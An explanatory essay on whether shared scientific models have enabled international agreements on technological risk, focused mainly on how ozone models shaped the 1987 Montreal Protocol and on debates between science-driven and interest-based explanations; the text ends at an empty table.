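# Have shared scientific models ever enabled international agreement on the risks of new technology?

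## What is a shared scientific model, and what can it do in a negotiation?

A shared scientific model is a quantitative account of how something works, with results that the parties to a negotiation accept or can each reproduce. States have had such models available when negotiating over ozone-depleting chemicals, nuclear tests, and the sulphur from power stations that causes acid rain. In some of these negotiations the model helped them agree, in ways that varied from case to case, but usually something else also favoured agreement, such as a cheap substitute for the chemical or better relations between the superpowers. In other cases governments accepted the science and still did little.

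Political scientists have studied this question since the 1970s, largely through environmental treaties and arms control. In both fields, governments had to set limits on something whose worst effects had not yet happened or could not be seen. Governments now face the same difficulty with advanced AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), so the earlier cases are relevant to it.

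### Models, assessments and networks of experts

A scientific model represents a selected part of the world, which philosophers call its target system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* gives the example of a small wooden car in a wind tunnel, which has the real car's shape but not its material. Even when a model is faithful, its users have to work out how its results apply to the target. Engineers who measure the drag on a 1:100 model of a ship cannot simply multiply by a hundred, because the relation between the model's drag and the real ship's is complicated and nonlinear. Most of the models that diplomats meet are sets of equations, but their users also have to work out how the results apply. A seismologist who has measured the tremor from an explosion still needs to know how the tremor's size relates to the explosion's.

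Modellers also simplify on purpose. They leave out features they think irrelevant and include assumptions they know to be false, such as a surface without friction. Every model is therefore wrong in some respect, and a reluctant delegation can always truthfully point to an error. The parties need to accept only that the model's errors are too small to change the answer to their question. Rivals who do not trust each other's scientists can check this by running the equations themselves, or by a model comparison, in which several independent models are run on the same inputs to see whether they agree.

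A scientific assessment, unlike a model, is an organised review in which many experts set out for governments what they know, what they dispute and what they do not know. It may draw on dozens of models or on none. *Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002) argues that an assessment changes minds only when its audience finds it salient (relevant to a choice they face), credible (scientifically believable) and legitimate (fairly produced). Each audience judges this for itself, so the same report can persuade one government and not another. The rules about who takes part and the way the problem is framed affect all three qualities, and improving one can weaken another. For example, involving governments may make the result more legitimate to them but make it look less independent to others.

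The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), set up by governments in 1988, illustrates the trade-off. Its member governments elect its chairman, and its founders made it intergovernmental partly because the United States Department of Energy had objected that earlier reviews left officials out. *Knowledge, Power and Order in the Construction of Environmental Politics* (Hughes, 2024) recounts this history and the political scientist Peter Haas's complaint that governments designed the panel "to keep science on a tight leash".

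Haas also developed the most widely used theory in this field. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on experts and diplomacy, Haas (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy aim. A whole profession does not qualify. Economists, for example, share methods, but only a subgroup such as the Keynesians might also share a project. Haas argued that members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate if the evidence turned against their causal beliefs, whereas an interest group would go on lobbying.

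Some sociologists doubt that such communities are more than a label. Demortain (2017), in *Experts and the production of international policy knowledge*, argued that their supposed members move between universities, ministries, firms and campaign groups, and form a loose network at best. The label may come from the analyst, or from the experts themselves, who gain authority by looking united. The objection is fair, and it means that a historian explaining a treaty has to show which people took which findings to which officials, rather than just point to a community of experts.

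### Outcomes and jobs

"Agreement" can mean at least three outcomes, and a model may help with one and not another. A binding treaty places legal duties on its parties, as the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals does. Voluntary rules are guidelines or moratoria that states or scientists follow without a treaty, like the safety guidelines for gene-splicing experiments that biologists drew up at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Unilateral restraint is a state holding back on its own, as the Soviet Union did when it stopped its nuclear tests in 1985 while the United States continued testing. Counting only treaties would miss some of science's influence, but crediting science with every act of restraint would overstate it.

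Negotiators have used models for four purposes. The best known is to predict a harm that all the parties would suffer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy part of the ozone layer, which shields every country from ultraviolet light. It matters that the harm is shared, because a model that showed some countries gaining would give them a reason to stay out of an agreement.

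Delegates who already accept that there is a problem can use a model to compare the effects of proposed limits. European governments did so in the early 1990s with a computer model called RAINS, which estimated how much acid would still fall on forests and lakes under each package of sulphur cuts. In one way, this requires less accuracy than prediction, because delegates may need only the order of the options, and an error that shifts every estimate by the same amount leaves that order unchanged.

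Errors matter more when a model is used to detect cheating. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, and each side then needed seismology to estimate the other's yields (the energy of an explosion, measured in kilotons of TNT). If such an estimate is uncertain by a factor of two, a reading of 150 kilotons is compatible with anything from 75 to 300, so it could make an honest party look like a cheat or hide a violation. Yield is also a common measure, a number the parties can use to write the limit itself. Verification, which means checking whether parties keep to an agreement, is difficult without one.

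Finally, a shared model can help negotiators divide costs. At the United Nations conference on the law of the sea in the 1970s, delegates used a model of deep-sea mining built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to estimate what fees a mining company could pay and still make a profit. The model was useful because both the countries that hoped to mine and the countries that hoped to collect the fees could test their own proposals with it. Nobody needed it to show that a danger was coming.

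### Do experts change what states want?

Haas argued that officials facing a new technical problem often do not know which outcome would serve their state's interests, whereas much of the study of international relations assumes that they do. In his theory, a crisis or a startling finding makes officials look for help, and specialists explain what causes the problem, who would win or lose from a given step, and which policies are workable. This advice can lead a government to redefine its interests or to see an interest it had not known about. If the specialists also take up posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence outlasts the crisis. Because one government's new position affects what others want, the change can spread to countries where the experts had little direct access.

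A rival account, which Haas himself set out, is that politicians defer to technical advice only when it helps them pursue ends they already have or build a coalition. They can also use uncertain figures to justify waiting, and blame the experts if a policy fails. *Science-Policy Interaction in International Environmental Politics* (Hickmann 2014) went further, concluding that national interests had considerably shaped both the production and the interpretation of key findings on ozone and climate. According to Hughes's summary, Karen Litfin's study of the ozone negotiations found that "knowledge brokers", the intermediaries who translate findings for policymakers, were decisive. Anyone can use a scientific result in an argument once scientists have published it, and Litfin thought that the interpretation mattered more than the fact.

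An example with invented figures shows why the two accounts are hard to tell apart from outside. Suppose a government accepts a limit when p × D > C, where p is the probability it assigns to the harm, D is the damage the harm would do to the country, and C is the cost of complying. If p is 10 per cent, D is $50 billion and C is $8 billion, the expected damage is $5 billion and the government refuses. If a new model persuades it that p is 20 per cent, the expected damage rises to $10 billion and it accepts. But it would also accept, with p still at 10 per cent, if its chemical industry found a substitute that lowered C to $4 billion. Either way, the government signs the same treaty. The inequality does not capture Haas's boldest claim, which concerns a government that had never considered D at all.

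The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Haas granted that the distribution of power strongly affects how far states follow their experts. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the same journal issue, found in a study of postwar economic management that experts could reach agreement only in areas that were not politically contentious. Knowledge can also discourage cooperation. In negotiations over international commodity arrangements, a consensus emerged that cooperating would bring no joint gains, and the efforts collapsed.

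Climate change is the hardest case for the theory. By the mid-1980s scientists had described the problem to governments and proposed policies, and in 1988 a conference in Toronto called for industrialised countries to cut their emissions by 20 per cent by 2005. Global emissions have kept rising. Hughes notes that Haas blamed the IPCC's intergovernmental design, but also American resistance, the cost of action and the unequal distribution of that cost. Someone who thinks that states' interests decide the outcome would have named the same last three causes. The theory explains what experts can do when the costs are bearable better than it explains why states agree in general.

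### How to tell whether a model mattered

A model that came before a treaty did not necessarily cause it. To establish whether experts had influence, Haas recommended tracing what they believed and did, showing their effect on decision-makers at several points in time, identifying the credible outcomes that their influence prevented, and exploring other explanations. Four questions adapt that advice for use in every case.

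1. Did the model come before the change of position? If a government had already decided on a ban when the results arrived, the model may have justified the decision but did not produce it.
2. Did decision-makers use it? Briefing papers, minutes and testimony from the time are better evidence than memoirs, whose authors know how the story ended.
3. Did it alter the text or the timing? Influence ought to leave a trace, such as a number in the treaty, a substance added to a list, or a deadline that moved.
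4. Would interests alone have produced the same result? This is the question about C in the sum above, and it calls for evidence on what compliance cost each party and whether that cost had recently fallen.

The fourth question seldom has a clear answer, because nobody can rerun the negotiation without the model. The nearest substitute is the one Haas asked for, which is to compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, before, during and after the experts' involvement. If two governments faced similar costs and only the one with well-placed scientists changed its position, interests alone don't explain the difference well. Hickmann's finding complicates the first question. A model may come before a government's change of position and still reflect what that government wanted, if the government paid for the research or chose which results to stress. That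 is one reason to give weight to results that a rival state has reproduced.

The choice of cases can also mislead. The ozone treaty is famous because it worked, and a reader who studies only famous treaties will find that scientists had a central role in most of them. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested the arguments of three well-regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to their outcomes. Each time, the conclusions differed from those of the original study.

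Successful negotiations alone cannot show whether a shared model makes a treaty more likely. Suppose that ten of fifty negotiations ended in a treaty, and that eight of those ten had a shared model, as did thirty-two of the forty that failed. The success rate would then be one in five both with a model (eight of forty) and without one (two of ten). Haas's evidence is open to this objection, because in several of the cases the journal issue covered, including nuclear arms control, whaling and ozone, the contributors credited the experts with bringing about the outcomes the experts preferred.

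Real cases are too few and too different from one another for such a count, and researchers disagree on what to count. *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, notes that discussions of the subject sometimes get stuck on how to define the outcome and which cases make a fair comparison. Still, the sample has to include the failures. In 1958, experts from the Soviet bloc and the West met in Geneva and agreed on a system for detecting nuclear tests, but no treaty banning all such tests was open for signature until 1996.

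## What did ozone models contribute to the Montreal Protocol?

In September 1987 governments meeting in Montreal agreed to halve production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. They relied heavily on model calculations, because nobody had yet established that CFCs had thinned the ozone layer anywhere. But over the previous twelve years one laboratory's forecast of the eventual ozone loss had varied between 4 and 19 per cent, and no model had foreseen the hole that opened over Antarctica. The models most clearly influenced the treaty's list of chemicals and the number it assigns to each, while governments settled the size of the cut by bargaining.

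### How CFCs destroy ozone

Albritton and Kuijpers (1999), in *Synthesis of the Reports of the Scientific, Environmental Effects*, date the first CFC to 1928, when chemists wanted something safer than the methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide then circulating in home refrigerators. CFCs do not burn, and they react with almost nothing. For the same reason nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they last for decades, and winds gradually carry them up to the stratosphere, the layer that holds more than 90 per cent of the world's ozone. There, strong ultraviolet light splits the molecules and releases chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone in two steps:

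Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom first pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. A stray oxygen atom then bonds with the one the chlorine took, forming another molecule of ordinary oxygen and freeing the chlorine to start again. One chlorine atom can therefore destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland realised in 1974 that CFCs would add far more chlorine to this cycle than nature does. Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a magazine article sceptical of the alarm over ozone, puts their forecast at a 7 to 13 per cent loss of ozone over a hundred years. The Los Angeles Times (1986) explained that a 5 per cent fall in ozone lets about 10 per cent more ultraviolet light reach the ground.

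The chlorine is active only some of the time. Some of it reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, and some joins with nitrogen dioxide to form chlorine nitrate. Neither compound attacks ozone, but other reactions release the chlorine again, so chemists call the compounds reservoirs. A modeller has to work out what share of the chlorine is active at each height, which depends on the speeds of many reactions, some of which nobody had measured well in the 1970s.

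### Why the forecasts kept changing

A panel of the United States National Research Council estimated in 1976 that CFCs would eventually destroy 7.5 per cent of the ozone. A second panel raised the estimate to 16.5 per cent, with half of the loss expected within thirty years. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) compares that result with a British government report that called the significance of such estimates doubtful. When the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) convened its ozone committee in Paris in November 1979, the members had to reconcile separate national reports. By 1984 the American estimate had fallen to between 2 and 4 per cent, and according to Reason, the National Academy of Sciences even thought total ozone might increase.

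These figures partly reflect different assumptions about emissions. Estimates from the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California changed only because the science did, since modellers there assumed the same emissions each time. Almost every year, they calculated how much ozone the world would finally lose if it went on emitting CFC-11 and CFC-12 at the 1974 rate. *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, by Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues, lists the results as 14 per cent in 1975, 7 in 1977, 19 in 1979, 5 in 1981, 4 in 1984 and 7 in 1985.

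Most of the change in the estimates since 1977 came from new measurements of reactions involving hydroxyl, a fragment of water that frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride. Hydroxyl also converts nitrogen dioxide into less reactive nitric acid. When laboratory results implied more hydroxyl in the stratosphere, the model produced more active chlorine and a larger ozone loss from CFCs. It also predicted less damage from the nitrogen oxides in supersonic aircraft exhaust, a separate concern at the time. The Livermore estimate for the aircraft went from a 10 per cent loss in 1974 to a 4 per cent gain in 1978 and back to a 7 per cent loss in 1981.

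By 1984 the forecast of ozone loss from CFCs had fallen by almost four-fifths in five years, which a government that wanted to wait could fairly cite. The models were much more consistent in predicting that large increases in chlorine would do serious damage. Richard Stolarski and Anne Douglass ran 329 versions of a model at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, each with reaction rates drawn at random from within their margins of error. With emissions at the 1985 rate, the average ozone loss was 6.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so a loss close to zero was quite possible. At three and a half times that rate, the average loss was 31 per cent, give or take 17. The case for a treaty therefore depended heavily on the economic question of whether CFC use would grow.

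### One assessment in place of several

The American academy had been issuing a report about every two years, and the British environment department had its own series. In 1984 three American agencies, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), UNEP, the European Commission and the West German research ministry agreed to sponsor a joint scientific assessment. *Introduction and Science Summary*, by Watson, Brasseur and colleagues, reports that about 150 scientists from eleven countries contributed. Small groups drafted the chapters at more than thirty meetings, and 32 people, most of them chapter heads and senior reviewers, reviewed the drafts in the Swiss Alps in July 1985. The result, WMO's *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* (1985), ran to three volumes. More than a hundred scientists had contributed to a similar WMO report in 1981, but the new one covered more of the subject and had more international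 sponsors.

The chapter on forecasts compared models. Its organisers asked modellers to run standard scenarios with the same reaction rates, but let each group treat air movements in its own way. Six groups from three countries, including one from the CFC maker DuPont, took part with one-dimensional models, which treat the atmosphere as a single column of air with no difference between pole and equator. For emissions held at the 1980 level, Johnston and colleagues report eventual ozone losses of roughly 5 to 9 per cent across the models. Anyone who disputed that range now had to explain why all six groups, including DuPont's, had arrived at it.

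The Soviet Union is conspicuously absent from the list of contributing countries. The assessment also can't be the reason governments began to negotiate, because twenty-one nations had adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985, months before the assessment went to the printers. The convention was a framework treaty that committed its members to cooperate on ozone but set no limits. Forecasts of ozone loss were close to their lowest when it was adopted.

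### Leesburg: trying out the options

Officials and experts met in Leesburg, Virginia, in September 1986 to compare ways of controlling CFCs. By then they were using models mainly to rank policies. According to UNEP's *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986), one set of calculations by Guy Brasseur, a Belgian modeller, implied that adding a ban on aerosol propellants to a cap on production capacity would reduce ozone loss in 2100 from 4 per cent to 3. Ivar Isaksen of Oslo University used a two-dimensional model, which distinguishes latitudes, and found marked losses at high latitudes within ten to twenty years under every scenario he tried. John Hoffman of the United States Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated that keeping the loss at 50 degrees north to 1 or 2 per cent would mean cutting emissions below their 1980 level.

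Hoffman's simplest calculation needed hardly any chemistry. Of every 100 kilograms of CFC-11 that escaped in 1987, 84 would still be in the air in 2000 and 56 in 2030. Countries would have to cut emissions by 85 per cent just to stop the concentration from rising. Freezing emissions would therefore fall far short of stopping the rise in chlorine, whatever the hydroxyl measurements turned out to be.

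Robert Watson of NASA, who had coordinated the 1985 assessment, closed the meeting with a summary of the science. He told the delegates that ozone responds to the total amount of chlorine in the stratosphere, regardless of which compound the chlorine came from or whether that compound had been used in a refrigerator or a spray can. This gave them a scientific reason to regulate a group of chemicals together rather than argue about one use at a time.

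### Würzburg: five models and one set of questions

Formal negotiations began in December 1986 and soon ran into a dispute over forecasts. In February 1987 the American delegation presented an EPA analysis of possible controls that relied on a single simplified model. Other delegations could not check it because no one had run the same scenarios on a different model. Mostafa Tolba, the Egyptian scientist who headed UNEP, later recalled that the Europeans and Americans had left that session with quite different predictions, and that he had feared the disagreement would become an excuse for doing nothing.

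UNEP invited seven experts to Würzburg, in West Germany, on 9 and 10 April. Four were American, and the others came from Belgium, Norway and the United Kingdom. UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) sets out nine scenarios, which EPA staff had developed from a draft article by Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat chairing the negotiations.

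| Case | Chemicals under control | Limit in developed countries | Compliance there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CFC-11, CFC-12 | Freeze at 1986 level | 80% |
| 2 | As case 1, with faster growth in methane | Freeze | 80% |
| 3 | CFC-11, CFC-12 | Freeze | 100% |
| 4 | CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113 | Freeze | 80% |
| 5 | CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113 | 25% cut | 80% |
| 6 | CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113, halons 1211 and 1301 | 50% cut | 80% |
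| 7 | As case 6, with faster growth in methane | 50% cut | 80% |
| 8 | As case 6 | 50% cut | 100% |
| 9 | All the main chlorine and bromine compounds | Worldwide freeze on emissions from 1990 | 100% |

Halons are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, and bromine destroys ozone even more efficiently than chlorine. In cases 1 to 8, developing countries could increase their use to about two and a half times the world average per head.

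The experts relied mainly on Peter Connell's approximation of the Livermore model, which was fast enough to run for many variations. They checked it against four fuller models on four of the nine cases. Donald Wuebbles's model at Livermore, Oak Sze's at the American firm AER, and Brasseur's in Belgium were one-dimensional, while Isaksen's was two-dimensional. For case 1, the freeze on two chemicals, the estimated ozone losses ranged from 1.7 to 3.3 per cent in 2020 and from 6.1 to 10.2 per cent in 2050. Across all four cases, the estimates agreed within a factor of two. Isaksen's model gave the largest global losses, and Connell's approximation gave somewhat smaller losses than the one-dimensional models.

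The experts expected a worldwide freeze to limit ozone loss to less than 2 per cent by 2050. They summarised this as a freeze on three CFCs and two halons, but the scenario also froze three other chlorine compounds. None of the weaker options came close to this result. Even in case 8, where every developed country halved its use, annual CFC-11 emissions rose from 298,000 tonnes in 1985 to 657,000 in 2050 because of assumed growth in other countries. The experts also warned against controlling only CFC-11 and CFC-12, because emissions of CFC-113, a solvent, would then grow sixfold over the same period and more halons would further increase the forecast ozone loss.

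The modellers cautioned that agreement among their models did not prove the models were right. The models handled chemistry and radiation in similar ways, so a mistake in the shared chemistry could shift all their results together, in either direction. Nobody had adequately tested any of the models against the real atmosphere. The modellers judged the choice of scenario to be the largest uncertainty, and they doubted some of the EPA's assumptions enough to ask for six simpler scenarios. A UNEP addendum of 24 April gives the results, all from Connell's approximation. With a freeze in the developed world and 3 per cent annual growth elsewhere, the future ozone loss depended strongly on whether developing countries were then using 10 or 25 per cent of the total.

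### Geneva: from findings to a draft

Tolba described the meeting to negotiators in Geneva less than three weeks later and left out most of its caution. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records him telling them that each modeller had run all nine scenarios and that the results were very similar, but only four of the scenarios had been run on all five models. He added that the models differed from one another by less than each one's own margin of error, which was mostly true, though only because those margins were wide. He concluded that nobody could any longer oppose controls "on the ground of scientific dissent". Peter Usher, who had chaired the Würzburg meeting for UNEP, concluded that negotiators could now use one representative model to test any proposal.

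Japan's representative regretted that UNEP had not invited his country to Würzburg and said a Japanese expert would have to examine the report. His complaint was as much about fairness as accuracy. European manufacturers questioned the scenarios' growth rates and the share of CFCs they assigned to developing countries, while an EPA official thought the growth rates were probably too low. No one seems to have disputed the chemistry. A scientific working group under Vladimir Zakharov, a Soviet delegate, endorsed the Würzburg conclusions in general and noted that every model showed an ozone loss of at least 1 per cent in every scenario, including the worldwide freeze.

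It is harder to show that the models changed anyone's position. The United States had argued throughout for controls on all the fully halogenated compounds, including halons, followed by deep cuts. The European Community arrived in Geneva willing to accept a freeze and then a 20 per cent cut, but its representative attributed this shift to Lang's draft, not to the Würzburg meeting. The best evidence that the models had influence concerns the choice of which chemicals to control. Zakharov's group advised treating all the long-lived, fully halogenated chemicals together, because a country could otherwise replace CFC-11 with something just as harmful. By the end of the session Tolba reported general agreement on freezing CFC-113 as well. The Community's representative warned that its own proposals covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12 and that any wider list would depend on the scientific information,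 and the Community accepted a wider list in September.

### Putting different chemicals on one scale

A treaty that covers many chemicals needs a way to add them up. A tonne of halon 1301 does far more damage to ozone than a tonne of CFC-22, most of which breaks down before it reaches the stratosphere. The ozone depletion potential is the conversion factor. Modellers calculate the ozone loss from a kilogram of a substance and divide it by the loss from a kilogram of CFC-11, so CFC-11 has a value of 1. The result depends on how much of the substance reaches the stratosphere and how efficiently its chlorine or bromine destroys ozone.

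Models that calculated different total losses gave more similar values for these ratios. For CFC-113 the AER model gave 0.84 and the Livermore model 0.78, and the Geneva working group settled on 0.8. An error in the hydroxyl chemistry shifts the calculated loss from both chemicals in the same direction, so much of it cancels in the ratio. The results for halons differed more. The two models gave 8 and 11.4 for halon 1301, partly because bromine destroys more ozone when more chlorine is present, and the group labelled its halon values provisional.

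Multiplying the working group's values by its figures for 1985 production shows how much the conversion matters.

| Chemical | Ozone depletion potential | Production (thousand tonnes) | Weighted production |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1.0 | 340 | 340 |
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 440 | 440 |
| CFC-113 | 0.8 | 160 | 128 |
| Halon 1301 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Halon 1211 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| Methyl chloroform | 0.1 | 550 | 55 |
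| CFC-22 | 0.05 | 210 | 10.5 |

CFC-11 and CFC-12 account for about 70 per cent of the weighted total. The two halons make up about 1 per cent of the tonnage but 12 per cent of the weighted total. Methyl chloroform, the largest chemical by mass, accounts for 5 per cent of the weighted total.

The weighted total also gives each country some choice about which chemicals to cut. Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113. Its weighted total is (1,000 × 1.0) + (1,000 × 0.8) = 1,800, so after a 50 per cent cut it may produce up to 900. It could halve both chemicals, make 900 tonnes of CFC-11 and no CFC-113, or make 1,125 tonnes of CFC-113 (1,125 × 0.8 = 900) and no CFC-11. The effect on ozone is about the same in each case, so other countries have no reason to object to its choice, and its government can keep the uses that would cost most to replace.

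The treaty that governments signed on 16 September 1987 used this system. It put five CFCs (11, 12, 113, 114 and 115) in one group and froze their weighted total at the 1986 level from the middle of 1989. The limit fell to 80 per cent of that level in 1993 and to 50 per cent in 1998. The treaty put halons in a second group and only froze them, starting in 1992. Developing countries with low consumption could delay compliance for ten years. The treaty's annex gives the five CFCs weights of 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 1.0 and 0.6, exactly as Zakharov's group had recommended in April, and takes the weights of 3 and 10 for the two halons from the same source.

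The 50 per cent figure, however, probably owes more to what each side thought it could afford than to any model forecast. A cut of that size was already an option before the modellers met, and they found that ozone would keep declining under it. Tolba wanted to reach zero by 2000, the Community offered a 20 per cent cut, and the Geneva draft contained a 20 per cent cut with a possible further 30.

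### The hole that no model predicted

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna Convention, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had been declining for several years and by 1984 was about 40 per cent below its earlier level. All the forecasts described so far predicted slow losses across the globe over many decades.

The chemistry missing from the models was partly known. Johnston and colleagues had listed several reactions that were very slow between gases but fast on the walls of laboratory vessels. In one of them, the two reservoirs, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, react and release chlorine in a form that sunlight can split. The researchers thought it conceivable that droplets in the stratosphere might provide similar surfaces, but they had no measurements good enough to put into a model. The winter air over Antarctica is isolated and cold enough for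 clouds to form in the stratosphere, and the cloud particles provide the surfaces.

Scientists still disagreed about the cause of the ozone hole while governments were negotiating. Some blamed CFCs, and others suspected a change in the winds or an effect of the solar cycle. At Leesburg, Watson had advised delegates not to let the hole influence their approach to the treaty and to give researchers a year or two to explain it. The scenarios at Würzburg did not include it. But the delegates all knew about it, and a sudden loss that no one could explain may well have made them less willing to wait. The official record isn't enough to tell whether it did.

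The explanation came just too late to inform the treaty. In August and September 1987, a NASA-led team flew instruments from southern Chile over Antarctica. They found chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the two reactions above, at least 100 times above its normal level, and by mid-September ozone dropped sharply wherever chlorine monoxide rose. The team announced its first results at the end of September, about two weeks after the treaty was signed.

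Since October 1986 more than a hundred scientists had also been rechecking nearly all the ground and satellite records for the Ozone Trends Panel (1988). They concluded that man-made chlorine was primarily responsible for the hole, where over half the ozone now disappeared in spring. They also found that winter ozone over the populated middle and high latitudes of the north had fallen by 2.3 to 6.2 per cent between 1969 and 1986, while most models gave a fall of 0.8 to 2.0 per cent for roughly the same region. But the panel rejected earlier claims, based on satellite data, that the world was losing about 1 per cent of its ozone a year, because the instruments had deteriorated in orbit and researchers had corrected for this wrongly.

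The models had therefore underestimated ozone loss, and this error strengthened the case for action. If measurements had shown no loss, the governments that signed the Protocol in 1987 would have looked hasty, and later governments might have trusted the next forecast less.

### Assessments on a timetable

The negotiators allowed for the possibility that the treaty's limits were wrong. Article 6 requires the parties to review the limits at least every four years from 1990, using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene panels of experts at least a year before each review. The experts report their findings, and the parties decide how to respond. According to WMO's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (1994), reports in 1988 and 1989 preceded the London amendment of 1990, another in 1991 preceded the Copenhagen amendment of 1992, and a fourth in 1994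 preceded the parties' 1995 meeting in Vienna. The pool of scientists also grew, and the 1994 report had 295 contributors and reviewers, including Russians, Indians and Chinese.

Some of the parties' decisions closely followed the scientists' findings. Before the London meeting, the scientists attributed the ozone hole to chlorine and bromine compounds and confirmed the ozone losses in the north. The parties then replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out and extended the controls to carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, which the 1987 treaty had not covered. Before the Copenhagen meeting, the scientists identified methyl bromide, a fumigant, as a significant cause of ozone loss, and the parties agreed to freeze its production and consumption. They also brought forward the phase-out dates.

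Albritton and Kuijpers compare the chlorine and bromine that the atmosphere would have held under each version of the treaty. Under the 1987 limits, the total would have kept rising, so the treaty would have failed if governments had treated that text as final. The London terms would have slowed the rise, and the projected total peaks and declines only under the Copenhagen terms. The comparison bears out the warning from Würzburg that every strategy then under discussion would still deplete the ozone layer.

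Later measurements have matched the projections of chlorine fairly well. Total chlorine in the lower atmosphere peaked in about 1994, and Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues estimated that it had fallen to roughly 92 per cent of that peak by the end of 2005. Scientists also kept revising the common measure of how much each chemical depletes ozone. In 1998 they lowered the value for methyl bromide from 0.6 to 0.4, after finding that oceans and soils remove more of it than they had thought.

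The panels reported on technology as well as science, so the sequence of reports and amendments does not by itself show that the science led the parties to tighten the treaty. In the round before Copenhagen, the panels identified substitutes in every sector that would allow countries to give up nearly all CFCs between 1995 and 1997, and many multinational companies were already moving faster than the treaty required. The parties therefore learned that the damage was worse than expected at the same time as they learned that it had become easier to stop.

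## Was the ozone agreement driven by science or by economic interest?

Science and economic interest explain different parts of the ozone agreement. Scientists gave governments their reason to negotiate and had the most influence on which chemicals the treaty covers. Economic interest better explains why nearly every country eventually joined. The timing is harder to attribute to either one, because the evidence of damage and the prospects for substitutes improved in the same few years, and chemical companies looked for substitutes only because scientists suspected that CFCs damaged the ozone layer.

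### A network with friends in government

Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) gives most of the credit for the agreement to an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and concerned officials. Its members gathered findings, passed them to governments and manufacturers, and helped both write their policies. They persuaded some individuals and in places took over the channels through which governments made decisions. In Haas's view, their greatest success was with the United States and DuPont, the largest CFC producer. When those two changed their positions, the situation changed for other governments and firms too, even those that no scientist had persuaded.

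The membership list is a weak point in this argument. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of Haas's network, includes Molina, Rowland, Stolarski and Watson, but also John Negroponte and Richard Benedick of the State Department. Benedick was the chief American negotiator, so if he counts as a member, the network shaped the American position almost by definition. People who took part in a success may also overrate their own share in it. Haas relied on more than 35 interviews, and participants have written much of the later history. *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (Canan, Andersen and colleagues, 2015), for example, presents a collection by scientists, diplomats and regulators who worked on the problem.

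Some of the American influence was commercial pressure. In early 1987 senators introduced bills to cut CFCs at home and restrict imports from countries that did not do the same. Haas records that Senator John Chafee asked Benedick at a hearing that May whether the bills had helped the negotiations, and Benedick said they had. The senators were responding to the science, but European exporters had reason to worry about the bills even if they thought the science was wrong.

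### The same findings, read two ways

In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), Karen Litfin points out that the European Community and the United States cited the same assessments. A forecast of moderate ozone loss many decades away could support waiting for better evidence, as the Europeans argued, or acting before the damage became irreversible, as the Americans did. Litfin concluded that framing decided the outcome. EPA staff shifted attention from the disputed forecasts of ozone loss to the rising amount of chlorine, which nobody disputed, and so made delay look like the risky choice. The Antarctic ozone hole made their precautionary argument more persuasive.

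Her account fits the record of the 1986 and 1987 meetings well, but it is hard to refute because any framing that prevailed would look decisive afterwards. The chlorine argument also relied on calculations that a clever advocate could not have invented, like the one Hoffman presented at Leesburg. The EPA staff had picked the relevant scientific result that was hardest to attack.

### Who stood to gain, and at what cost?

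In *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta predicted each country's position from how badly the pollution would hurt it and how much it would pay to cut emissions. They expected a vulnerable country with low costs to push for a strict treaty, and a less vulnerable country with high costs to resist one. They called countries that scored high on both measures intermediates, and those that scored low on both bystanders. Their predictions broadly matched the positions governments took on ozone in 1987 and on sulphur in 1985.

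Economic interest explains the positions of northern European countries well. Norwegians and Britons are about equally prone to skin cancer, but Norway made no CFCs and wanted strict controls, while Britain, home of the producer ICI, resisted them. Economic interest also explains the stalemate before 1985, when each side proposed the measure that would cost it least. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries proposed a worldwide ban on most CFC aerosols, which several of them had already imposed at home. The European Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which it had adopted in 1980.

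Economic interest explains the American position less well. The United States had banned most CFC aerosols, the easiest use to replace, in 1978, so further cuts would fall on refrigerators, foams and solvents. The European Community still used large amounts of CFCs in spray cans and could have made its first cuts cheaply. On cost alone, it should have been keener on cuts than the United States. American firms, having lost their aerosol market, may have wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules. That motive was economic, but it arose from a ban that the United States had imposed because of Molina and Rowland's work.

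### The American sums

The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), drew attention to how favourable the treaty looked to the United States. He used EPA estimates published after the signing, in billions of 1985 dollars:

| | Montreal Protocol | United States acting alone |
|---|---|---|
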